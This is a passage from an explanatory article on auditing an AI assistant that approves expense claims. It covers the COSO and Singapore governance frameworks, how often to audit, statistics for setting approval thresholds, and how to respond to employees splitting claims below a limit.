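COSO's guidance on generative AI, published on 23 February 2026, is the most directly useful to auditors. In it, Emett and colleagues apply the 17 principles of COSO's general control framework to eight types of AI capability, and add minimum controls and starter metrics that organisations can test. According to Deloitte, the capabilities include automated transaction processing, autonomous task execution and AI-powered monitoring. An assistant that reads receipts and approves claims probably belongs to several of these types. An auditor who tested only how accurately it reads receipts would miss that it can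 also approve claims.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI came a month earlier, on 22 January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Under the framework, organisations should set approval checkpoints and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. This is advice on deployment, but it also helps auditors, who can't test whether software follows a company's checkpoints unless the company has written them down.

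How often to audit depends on how much the assistant does alone. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of security in agents' commerce, describes a level of autonomy at which the agent acts within its policies and people only review it periodically. That review is then the main human check, so a misread rule can keep costing money until the next one. At forty claims a month, a quarterly audit could find 120 wrong claims and a loss of $44,940.

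Even when a threshold worked as configured, auditors should also check whether approvers had time to read what it sent them for review. VA policy limits most approving officials to 25 card accounts. VA OIG found 26 officials above that limit, who together had about 240,800 purchases in the year, or about 37 each per working day on top of their other duties. Fourteen officials who approved prosthetics purchases averaged more than 90 a day.

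### Moving the threshold up or down

Audit findings can replace the guesses in the threshold formula. The $750 threshold is based on an assumed error rate of 2%. Assuming the other inputs are right, the threshold should fall to $375 if a random sample shows that 4% of claims are wrong, and it can rise to $1,500 if only 1% are wrong.

Small samples rarely justify either change. If an auditor finds three errors in 150 claims, her best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The corresponding thresholds run from about $260 to over $3,600. With 30 errors in 1,500 claims, the range of thresholds narrows to roughly $530 to $1,110. An organisation that handles a few hundred claims a year may need to combine several audits to estimate its error rate with useful precision, and it can combine them only if the assistant has not changed in between.

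Other findings call for a different response:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One misread rule caused most of the errors | Correct the rule and recheck every claim it affected |
| Claims cluster just below the threshold | Group related claims and review some of the cluster at random |
| Individual claims are sound but the total is too high | Lower the cumulative limit |
| Approved amounts omit tax or currency | Correct the calculation |
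| A standing approval has no current purpose | Withdraw it and give the others end dates |

Lowering the threshold may only move the cluster of claims at $749 to a lower amount. Czech officials adjusted to new thresholds within months, and employees could learn about a $700 limit just as quickly. Random review is harder to avoid because a claim of any amount could be checked. If a reviewer reads a random one in ten of the claims below the threshold, and someone submits forty padded claims, the chance of her seeing none of them is less than 2%.

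Until the auditor finds the cause of an error, the organisation can send every claim of that kind to a person. This is expensive for a week or two, but it costs less than another forty wrong approvals. Once the auditor has corrected the cause, the old threshold may be suitable again.

Raising a threshold needs more care because an error repeated across claims can then affect larger sums. At $1,500, forty claims just below the threshold would total almost $60,000, and one misread rule could cost half of that. The cumulative limit should stay the same until the organisation has evidence about the larger claims. Claims between $750 and $1,500 already go to a reviewer, so the organisation can have the assistant record how it would have decided each one and compare that with a careful person's decision.

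The US limit for the simplest federal purchases rose from $2,500 in 1994 to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. Consumer prices rose by only about two-thirds over the whole period, so inflation explains a small part of the change. A higher limit saves paperwork and makes splits rarer by definition, because two payments of $3,000 together no longer exceed it. After raising a threshold, an organisation should therefore apply both the old and the new values to its payment records for a while, because it could otherwise mistake the effect of the new definition for better behaviour.
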